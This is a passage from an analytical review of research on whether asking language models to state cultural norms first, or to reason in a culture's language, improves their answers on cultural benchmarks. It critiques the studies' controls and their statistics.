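Here aᵢ is the number of the most common answer to question i, rᵢ is the number of the model's answer, and D is the largest possible distance. The score is not a percentage of correct answers. The formula squares the differences, so one answer three steps away counts as much as nine answers one step away.

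The table shows the scores for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. "Survey examples" means the prompt contained example questions and answers instead of norms.

| Model | No norms | Survey examples | Topic only | Most common answers | Ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.19 | 61.66 | 61.11 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 62.05 | 64.77 | 65.80 | 64.12 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 67.21 | 66.40 | 68.24 | 65.94 |

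The topic-only norms are the closest to recall, and they changed the score by less than a point. Norms based on the most common answers helped more, by up to 2.69 points, but they contain information the experimenters supplied. These norms also did better than the survey examples for all three models, so phrasing survey answers as norms seems to help.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoners benefit more. The results from the three models support this, but the models also differ in size and in the models they came from. Part of the advantage comes from writing better norms. R1-Qwen-7B gained 0.44 points when it used its own norms and 1.99 when it used norms written by R1-Qwen-14B.

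A comparison with models that don't write a reasoning trace suggests that reasoning itself added only 0.3 to 0.4 points to the benefit. R1-Qwen-14B gained 2.69 points from its norms, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained 2.30 and finished with the higher score (68.86 against 68.24). The corresponding Llama models gained 1.47 points with reasoning and 1.14 without it.

Wang and colleagues also trained R1-Qwen-14B to bring up norms by itself. They gave it a survey question and a norm and had it write traces until one ended in the most common answer. They then trained it on these traces with the norm removed from the prompt. This raised the score from 65.55 to 66.73, and further training on pairs of good and bad responses raised it to 66.90. Training on traces written without norms gave 66.20. On a second test of cultural values, the traces without norms did slightly better than those with norms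 (60.38 against 60.05), and the further training brought the score to 60.52. These results are weak evidence that norms improve the training traces.

In one example, the question is whether an American would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, and the most common answer is yes. Before training, the model appealed to empathy in its trace and chose no. Afterwards, it cited American norms of health, safety and community well-being, and chose yes. Such norms are vague enough to support either answer. Because the researchers kept only traces that ended in the most common answer, the model may have learned the answer and a justification for it together.

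All these experiments measure agreement with survey respondents, not factual correctness. As with the votes behind CulturalBench, the gold answer doesn't show how many people disagree. This may also explain why the ranked answers helped so little. They give the model more information about the country, but knowing what the minority thinks doesn't raise its score.

### Restricting the answer to extracted cues

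In all these methods, a model can state a norm and then ignore it. Zhang, Kosugi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Question Answering Considering Language- and Culture-Specific Knowledge*, tried to prevent this with a prompt in two stages:

1. The model lists any cultural or linguistic cues in the question and in each option, along with how each cue changes the meaning. It writes "none" if the question has no clear cue, explains the changes in English, and doesn't choose an option yet.
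2. The model chooses an option using only those cues.

One example question is what it means when a man smiles and shakes his head at a dinner invitation. An English speaker would probably say he is declining, while a Hindi speaker may take the gesture as a yes.

The prompt was tested on difficult common-sense questions in seven languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for this prompt and for a comparison prompt that asks the model to restate the question in English first.

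| Model | Direct answer | English restatement first | Cues first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.8 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.8 | 22.7 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0 | 27.5 | 31.4 |

The restatement prompt is a useful control because it also adds a stage before the answer. It helped two models slightly and made GPT-5 nano worse, so an extra stage alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

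The low scores are a reason for caution, however. The test consists of questions that models tend to get wrong. If they all have five options, like the Japanese example that Zhang and colleagues give, random guessing would score 20%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below that, so a prompt that made it change its answers at random could have raised its score. The results for the other two models are better evidence.

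Zhang and colleagues also tried three variants of the prompt, such as translating the instructions or adding a native persona, but these made little difference. None of the variants removed the restriction in the second stage, so it isn't clear whether the restriction helps or whether listing the cues is enough.

Restricting the model to its own list of cues can also force it to rely on details it has invented. In the worked example for the Hindi question, the model listed bright eyes as a cue for "agree" and a lack of eye contact as a cue for "reject", but the question mentions a smile and nothing about the man's eyes.

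### When to ask for the norm first

Asking for the convention first is most likely to help when the model has already learned it, the user has implied their country without naming it, and the answer follows almost directly from the convention, as with units and currencies. It is less likely to help with advice about health or family life, where people from the same country differ and applying the norm is harder than recalling it.

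Asking the model to state the convention first can't help much when it has never learned the custom. *SEA-NLI* attributes most errors on its Southeast Asian questions to missing knowledge, and finds that prompts with cultural information help more than step-by-step reasoning. One of its questions depends on knowing that a Golden Pillow is a Thai variety of durian. A model without this knowledge might reason at length and still interpret it as bedding. Reasoning also makes answers longer, and *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) points out that this burden falls on people who use less common units.

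The instruction should let the model answer that no custom applies. CAPRI's prompt allows "unknown", and Zhang and colleagues' prompt allows "none". Without such an option, the model may well invent a custom. It also makes sense to ask where and when the custom holds. In the Ghost Festival question, this might have led Qwen3-32B to connect the haircut taboo with the first lunar month, though nobody has tested whether it would.

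For important answers, it is safer to have the model state the norm in one step and answer in another, with a check in between. Models often follow a false norm in the prompt, and a false norm they write themselves could mislead them in the same way.

A user can check a norm by asking the model about it and its opposite in a new conversation. *TALES* (2025) suggests that this could catch some invented customs. Annotators from 71 regions of India found many cultural errors in stories by six models, but the models answered direct questions about the same kinds of material with surprisingly high accuracy. But a model can repeat the same false claim in every conversation, so a custom that matters still needs to be confirmed by a source outside the model, preferably someone who knows the region.

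Stereotypes need a different check, because a norm that holds in a country can still be wrong for a particular user. One option is to keep the country the same and change the user. If a user who asks their parents before making medical decisions and a user who prefers to decide alone get the same advice about involving the family, the model is either ignoring both users or answering from the stereotype. Removing the country from the prompt can help distinguish the two. If the advice about family disappears, it probably came from the country rather than from anything the user said.

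## Changing the language in which the model reasons

People write about Chinese festivals mostly in Chinese. A model may therefore have learned a norm such as the swimming taboo mainly from Chinese text, and may recall it more easily when it reasons in Chinese. If so, having the model reason in Chinese could help even when telling it to state the norm first does not.

The idea that a model's recall depends on the language it uses is older than reasoning models. *X-FACTR* (2020) tested early multilingual models on facts and found that they recalled almost half of the facts in only one language. *BertaQA* (2024) asked the same questions in Basque and English. A version of Llama 2 further trained on Basque text answered questions about Basque culture better in Basque and general questions better in English. *MultiLoKo* (2025) found that models often answered locally sourced questions better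 in the original language than in English, with Hindi as an exception.

These studies changed the language of the question, which can also indicate which culture the question is about. For example, in *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo what people call the tradition of one family giving another money at a marriage. In Hindi, it described *dahej*, which the bride's family gives to the groom's. In Arabic, it described *mahr*, which the groom or his family gives to the bride. In English, it used the general terms "dowry" and "bride price". The Hindi and Arabic questions may have helped the model recall a norm, or they may only have indicated which country to discuss. A study can avoid this problem by keeping the question in English, naming the country, and changing only the language of the reasoning trace.

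### How x1 learned to choose a language

Ye and colleagues trained their x1 models to do this, using traces that the original models wrote themselves:

1. The original model answers 200 general questions and translates its own reasoning traces into 30 languages. A program that rates translations removes the worst ones.
2. Ye and colleagues train a copy of the model on these traces, each of which opens with a marker naming its language. The copy can then reason in a named language while still answering in the language of the question.
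3. They take 4,413 questions about 45 countries and regions from CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions drawn from social media. For each question, they collect one trace in English and one in another language, usually the culture-associated one. If the original model reasons in English, it writes the English trace and the copy writes the other.
4. GPT-5-mini scores each final response from 0 to 10 for how well it answers the question and reflects the norm that CultureBank lists.
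5. Ye and colleagues discard ties and train the original model on the higher-scoring trace and response. Some extra examples ask the model only to name the better language.

The English trace is sometimes better than the one in the local language, so x1 learns to choose a language rather than always use the local one. In tests, it chose the local language more often for cultures on which the original model had done badly.

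The table shows the percentage of CulturalBench questions that each model answered correctly before and after this training.

| Model | Reasoning on, original → x1 | Change | Reasoning off, original → x1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.85 → 72.74 | +1.89 | 68.76 → 68.46 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.24 → 81.58 | +3.34 | 75.50 → 76.07 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.26 → 81.99 | +0.73 | 78.76 → 80.47 | +1.71 |
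| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.63 → 49.04 | +10.41 | 29.58 → 44.82 | +15.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.19 → 60.88 | +3.69 | 35.02 → 51.13 | +16.11 |

All five models improved with reasoning on, and they also gained 0.7 to 4.4 points on FORK. Qwen3-14B's 3.3-point gain is probably real, but Qwen3-32B's 0.7-point gain could easily be noise.

### Benefit and harm rates

An overall gain doesn't show whether it came from the questions on which x1 changed language. Ye and colleagues therefore looked at those questions separately and defined two rates:

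- The benefit rate is the share of all questions that the original model got wrong and x1 got right after switching language.
- The harm rate is the share of all questions that the original model got right and x1 got wrong after switching language.

Suppose x1 switched language on 800 of CulturalBench's 1,696 questions, corrected 100 wrong answers and turned 60 correct answers into wrong ones. As shares of all 1,696 questions, the benefit rate would be 5.9% and the harm rate 3.5%, for a net benefit of 2.4 percentage points.

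In the real results, the benefit rate was higher than the harm rate on both cultural benchmarks. The net benefit was larger than in maths and stayed about the same from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B. Ye and colleagues conclude that culture-associated languages have an advantage that persists in larger models.

But both rates compare x1 with the original model, so they include every effect of the training. If the training had made x1 better at cultural questions in every language, the benefit rate would exceed the harm rate on questions where x1 switched languages, even if switching itself didn't help.

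Ye and colleagues' maths results suggest that something like this can happen. They took questions on which x1 had not switched language and split them by whether its trace mixed in other languages more or less than the original model's trace did. On primary-school maths, the net benefit was 0.26 points where mixing had increased and 0.21 where it had decreased. On competition maths, the figures were 0.85 and 0.11. Ye and colleagues take the larger benefits where mixing increased as a sign that mixing languages helps. But increased mixing can't explain why x1 also improved slightly where it mixed languages less.

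### Whether better recall explains the gain

Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate recall in culture-associated languages. But they also compared recall between x1 and the original model rather than between languages, and their recall scores include traces that x1 wrote in English.

The way Ye and colleagues selected the training examples could have improved both the recall scores and the answers. GPT-5-mini selected responses that reflected a documented norm, and a trace that clearly states the relevant norm is more likely to lead to such a response. Training on the selected examples would then teach x1 to state relevant norms and give answers that fit them, whatever language it reasons in. Ye and colleagues say the training adds no knowledge, because the model wrote all the traces, but each comparison shows the model which of two responses fits CultureBank better.

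The scores with reasoning off also suggest causes other than language. x1 writes no trace in that mode, so it can't benefit from reasoning in a better language, yet Qwen3-32B gained more with reasoning off than with it on. The distilled models gained much more with reasoning off, but probably mostly because they learned to answer without a trace, so their gains are weaker evidence about norms. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B fit Ye and colleagues' explanation better, because nearly all of their gains came with reasoning on. However, training on selected traces could also produce that pattern if it improved a model's reasoning but not its direct answers.

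Ye and colleagues trained the models further on the choice of language using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The winning trace was the preferred response. After this training, the three Qwen3-based x1 models scored 0.2 to 0.9 points lower on CulturalBench, though two of them improved on FORK. These changes are small, but they don't suggest that a stronger preference for the winning language produces more correct answers.

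### The missing control

To separate the effect of language from that of selection, Ye and colleagues would need to apply the same procedure to English traces alone. The original model would write two English traces for each CultureBank question, GPT-5-mini would score both responses, and the researchers would train on the better one.

Selecting the higher-scoring of two traces can improve the training examples even if the traces differ only by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the higher of two independent scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points on GPT-5-mini's scale, the selected traces would score about 1.1 points above the average trace. Two English traces would probably tie more often than an English and a Chinese one, so the researchers would need extra pairs to get the same number of examples.

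Another control would need no new training. Because x1 marks the language at the start of its trace, an experimenter could make it reason in English on every question and compare the results with those it gets when it selects the language itself. If x1 did equally well in English, the language of the trace would not explain its advantage over the original model.

Ye and colleagues report neither control. They compared x1 with ordinary fine-tuning only in maths, because CultureBank has no reference answers to train on. The ordinary fine-tuning also used ready-made solutions instead of the model's own traces, and after it Qwen3-4B's score on primary-school maths fell from 77% to 51%. The comparison therefore doesn't show what selecting among English traces would do.

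Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *MET*. They had models reason about moral dilemmas in six languages, kept the traces that ended in the correct answer, and trained each model on its own successful traces. On one of several test sets of dilemmas, which was entirely in English, scores with the same prompt before and after training rose from 42.4 to 47.6 for Qwen3-4B, from 42.7 to 44.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 33.6 to 35.0 for Gemma3-4B. The models were supposed to reason in English on this set, so a switch to another language is unlikely to have caused the gains.

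Selection can therefore improve answers to social questions without the model changing language when it answers. The evidence is indirect because the training traces were in six languages and the task was moral judgement rather than knowledge of customs. The two Qwen models improved about as much as x1, so selection alone could plausibly explain x1's improvement.

### Changing the language without retraining

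In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the training problem by starting a model's trace with a word in the language they wanted, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish. The model usually continued in that language. They used the hard version of CulturalBench, kept the questions in English, and compared English reasoning with reasoning in each country's most widely spoken language.

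Tam and colleagues report improvements in only two regions, averaging 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. The gain in Oceania is odd because most people in Australia and New Zealand speak English. If these are the countries in that group, the models should have reasoned in English in both conditions, and the gain would mostly reflect noise. The paper's general claim that cultural tasks benefit from reasoning in other languages therefore seems too strong.

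Agarwal and colleagues found larger gains with a different method. They tested ten models, including Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of questions:

- CultureAtlas, which asks whether a stated cultural norm is true or false
- BLEnD, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries
- Social IQa, which has multiple-choice questions about ordinary social situations

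Agarwal and colleagues had each model answer a training set of questions, reasoning in each of 13 languages. They grouped the questions by meaning and recorded which language gave the highest accuracy in each group. For a new question, they found the closest group and had the model reason in that group's best language.

Reasoning in the chosen languages raised accuracy by 18.2% on CultureAtlas, 8.1% on BLEnD and 4.9% on Social IQa, compared with the better of two baselines, no reasoning and English reasoning. These are relative gains, so an 18.2% improvement on a score of 60% would bring it to about 71%. The gains are unlikely to come from training, because the models' parameters didn't change, or from a lucky choice among 13 languages, because Agarwal and colleagues chose the languages using different questions from the ones they tested.

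However, the language in which a model did best often had no connection with the culture. Gemma-3-1B did best in Vietnamese on CultureAtlas norms from every country, and Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, did worst in Korean on BLEnD questions about North Korea. Sometimes the language and culture did match, as when Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, did best in French for France. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that languages don't map cleanly onto countries. They still attribute the gains to language-specific knowledge, and note that models sometimes did better in languages with less training text than in English. But none of their 13 languages has as little text as Swahili or Telugu.

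A simpler possible explanation for the Vietnamese result is that reasoning in Vietnamese made Gemma-3-1B answer "true" more often. This could raise its accuracy for every country without improving recall. For example, if 60% of the norms in a true/false test are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The gain on Social IQa also suggests that something other than recall of local customs contributes, since its questions don't ask about particular cultures.

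To test this, Agarwal and colleagues could have compared their method with a baseline that always uses each model's best language. They could also have reported accuracy separately for true and false norms, as in the two-sided possession test.

### Norms that GPT-4o wrote in English and other languages

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Ye and colleagues. They had GPT-4o describe daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, including food, weddings and death. It described each country in both English and the country's main language.

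GPT-4o first wrote statements of the form "if someone does this, then that follows". Over three rounds, it added steps between and after the two actions. One Indonesian chain goes from looking for breakfast to having *lontong* (rice cakes), choosing a side dish and finding *soto ayam* (chicken soup). After removing duplicates, Tonga and colleagues had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages, a collection they call a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph.

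Two native speakers from each country judged whether each statement in a sample was correct and specific to the country, and whether each chain was coherent. The table shows the percentage of positive judgements for the four countries with two versions.

| Country | Correct, English / local | Specific to the country, English / local | Coherent chain, English / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9 / 85.2 | 80.8 / 59.1 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
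| Egypt | 89.2 / 82.8 | 56.9 / 13.4 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 88.3 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 55.9 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 81.0 / 70.7 | 40.0 / 42.1 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

The English statements were correct more often in all four countries, by 2 to 10 points. This is evidence against the idea that models always recall norms best in the local language.

The evidence on coherence is weaker. Tonga and colleagues report a higher average for English, but that average appears to include England, which has only an English version. Across the other four countries, the local-language chains were slightly more coherent, at 71.9% against 70.4%, but they were also shorter, and longer chains have more room for errors. The Japanese chains had an average length of about 4, compared with 18 for the English chains about Japan.

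The largest differences are in whether a statement is specific to the country, which isn't the same as whether it is true. GPT-4o may mention what a foreigner would notice when it writes about Egypt in English, but describe ordinary life in a way that fits many countries when it writes in Arabic. The Arabic version was also in Modern Standard Arabic, which Arab countries share, and this may help explain why judges found only 13% of its statements specific to Egypt.

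### Giving these norms to smaller models

Tonga and colleagues then gave the most relevant statements or chains to 12 smaller models, which answered multiple-choice questions about Indonesia and Arab countries. They write in their abstract that English chains produced the largest gains, but the results for these questions don't support that. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

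| Supplied knowledge | Indonesia, English prompt | Indonesia, Indonesian prompt | Arab countries, English prompt | Arab countries, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statements | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| English chains | +0.7 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Local-language statements | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Local-language chains | +1.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Statements in the local language helped most when the prompt was in English, while English statements did slightly better when the prompt was in the local language. Most of the differences are below one percentage point, and several models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on the Arab questions regardless of the statements they received. Some individual models changed much more. Given an English prompt, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% on the Arab questions to 53.6% with English statements and 59.6% with Arabic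 ones. Given an Arabic prompt, it fell from 47.9% to 40.5% with English statements and 37.5% with Arabic ones.

The advantage of English appears when the models write stories. Human judges rated the stories from 1 to 10 for how well they reflected the culture. Supplying chains raised the ratings of Llama-3.1-8B's English stories by an average of 1.4 points across China, Indonesia and Egypt. Its stories in the local languages improved by 1.6 points for Indonesia, 0.3 for China and not at all for Egypt.

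But this comparison also changes the language of the story. Before the model received any chains, Llama's Arabic stories scored 2.1 out of 10 for fluency, compared with 8.9 for its English stories set in Egypt. A model that writes Arabic this poorly is unlikely to show much benefit from better knowledge of Egypt.

### Separating fluency from knowledge

A local language could make norms easier to recall and also make everything else harder. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these effects in about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general and culture-specific questions in both English and the local language, with no reasoning trace. They estimated a model's ability θ on each set from

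P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the question. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English on cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English on general questions).

The second bracket measures how much worse the model is in the local language overall. Subtracting it should leave the local language's advantage for cultural knowledge.

For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on general ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.95. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time in English, those differences would reduce its accuracy to about 53% on a cultural question and 31% on a general one. Across all models and languages, the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases. In Chinese and French, models did better on cultural questions than they did in English.

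Translation may account for part of this gap. The general questions come from a benchmark of English exam questions translated into other languages. The cultural questions come from local sources, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Any loss in translation would lower performance in the local language on general questions and in English on cultural ones, and both effects would raise the knowledge gap. Native speakers removed poor translations, but even a good translation can lose the associations of a local term. General and cultural questions written originally in both languages would give a fairer comparison.

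Fluency explains some of the disagreement between studies. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the question's language, but sometimes make mistakes when they translate a question into English. In *Macaron*, Elsetohy and colleagues found that models did better on questions in English than on the same questions in the local language for nearly every culture except China's, but the gap almost disappeared in reasoning models. Tam and colleagues found that maths scores fell slightly when models reasoned in Chinese instead of English (from 87.7% to 85.9%) and far more when they reasoned in Swahili (from 57.4% to 25.9%). Reasoning in a language associated with the culture would have to improve recall a great deal to make up for a loss like the one in Swahili.

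But fluency can't explain all of these results. Agarwal and colleagues generally found larger gains in smaller models, which are usually less fluent in languages other than English. GPT-4o's statements about China were also correct slightly more often in English, although Chinese is one of the languages with the most training text.

Differences in task probably matter too. Ye and colleagues measured whether a model chose the gold answer after reasoning, while Tonga and colleagues asked people to judge norms that GPT-4o wrote without being given a question. English could be better for describing a country's customs in general, even if Chinese were better for finding the one norm needed to answer a question.

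Learning about a culture in its language may also matter more than reasoning in that language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compared Qwen3-8B with a version further trained on Japanese text, and with a third model built from that version and trained to reason only in Japanese. On questions about everyday morality in Japan, the three models scored 70.8%, 88.3% and 86.7%, respectively. The second model's extra training included more than Japanese text, so its gain may not be due to language alone. Still, that gain came before the model learned to reason consistently in Japanese.

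### An experiment that changes only the language

A better test would use one unmodified model, keep the questions in English and vary only the language of the reasoning. It would also need questions about other cultures as a control. Suppose reasoning in Chinese instead of English raises accuracy by 2 points on questions about China and lowers it by 3 points on questions about Brazil. The 3-point loss estimates how much reasoning in Chinese lowers accuracy in general, so the advantage specific to Chinese culture would be about 5 points. If Chinese helped equally with both countries, like Vietnamese in Gemma-3-1B, the cause would probably not be easier recall of Chinese norms.

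Even a clear advantage for reasoning in Chinese could mean either that the model recalls better norms in Chinese or that it recalls the same norms and applies them better. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could translate a finished English trace into Chinese, remove the conclusion from both versions, and have the model answer from each. Both versions would contain the same norms, so any difference in the answers would come from the language or from translation errors.

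A good first test would be to translate Qwen3-32B's English trace for the Ghost Festival question into Chinese. If the model still chose the haircut, the x1 version's correct answer would more likely have come from the norms in its trace, or from its extra training, than from reasoning in Chinese. If the model switched to swimming, the language would have changed how it used the norms it had already recalled.
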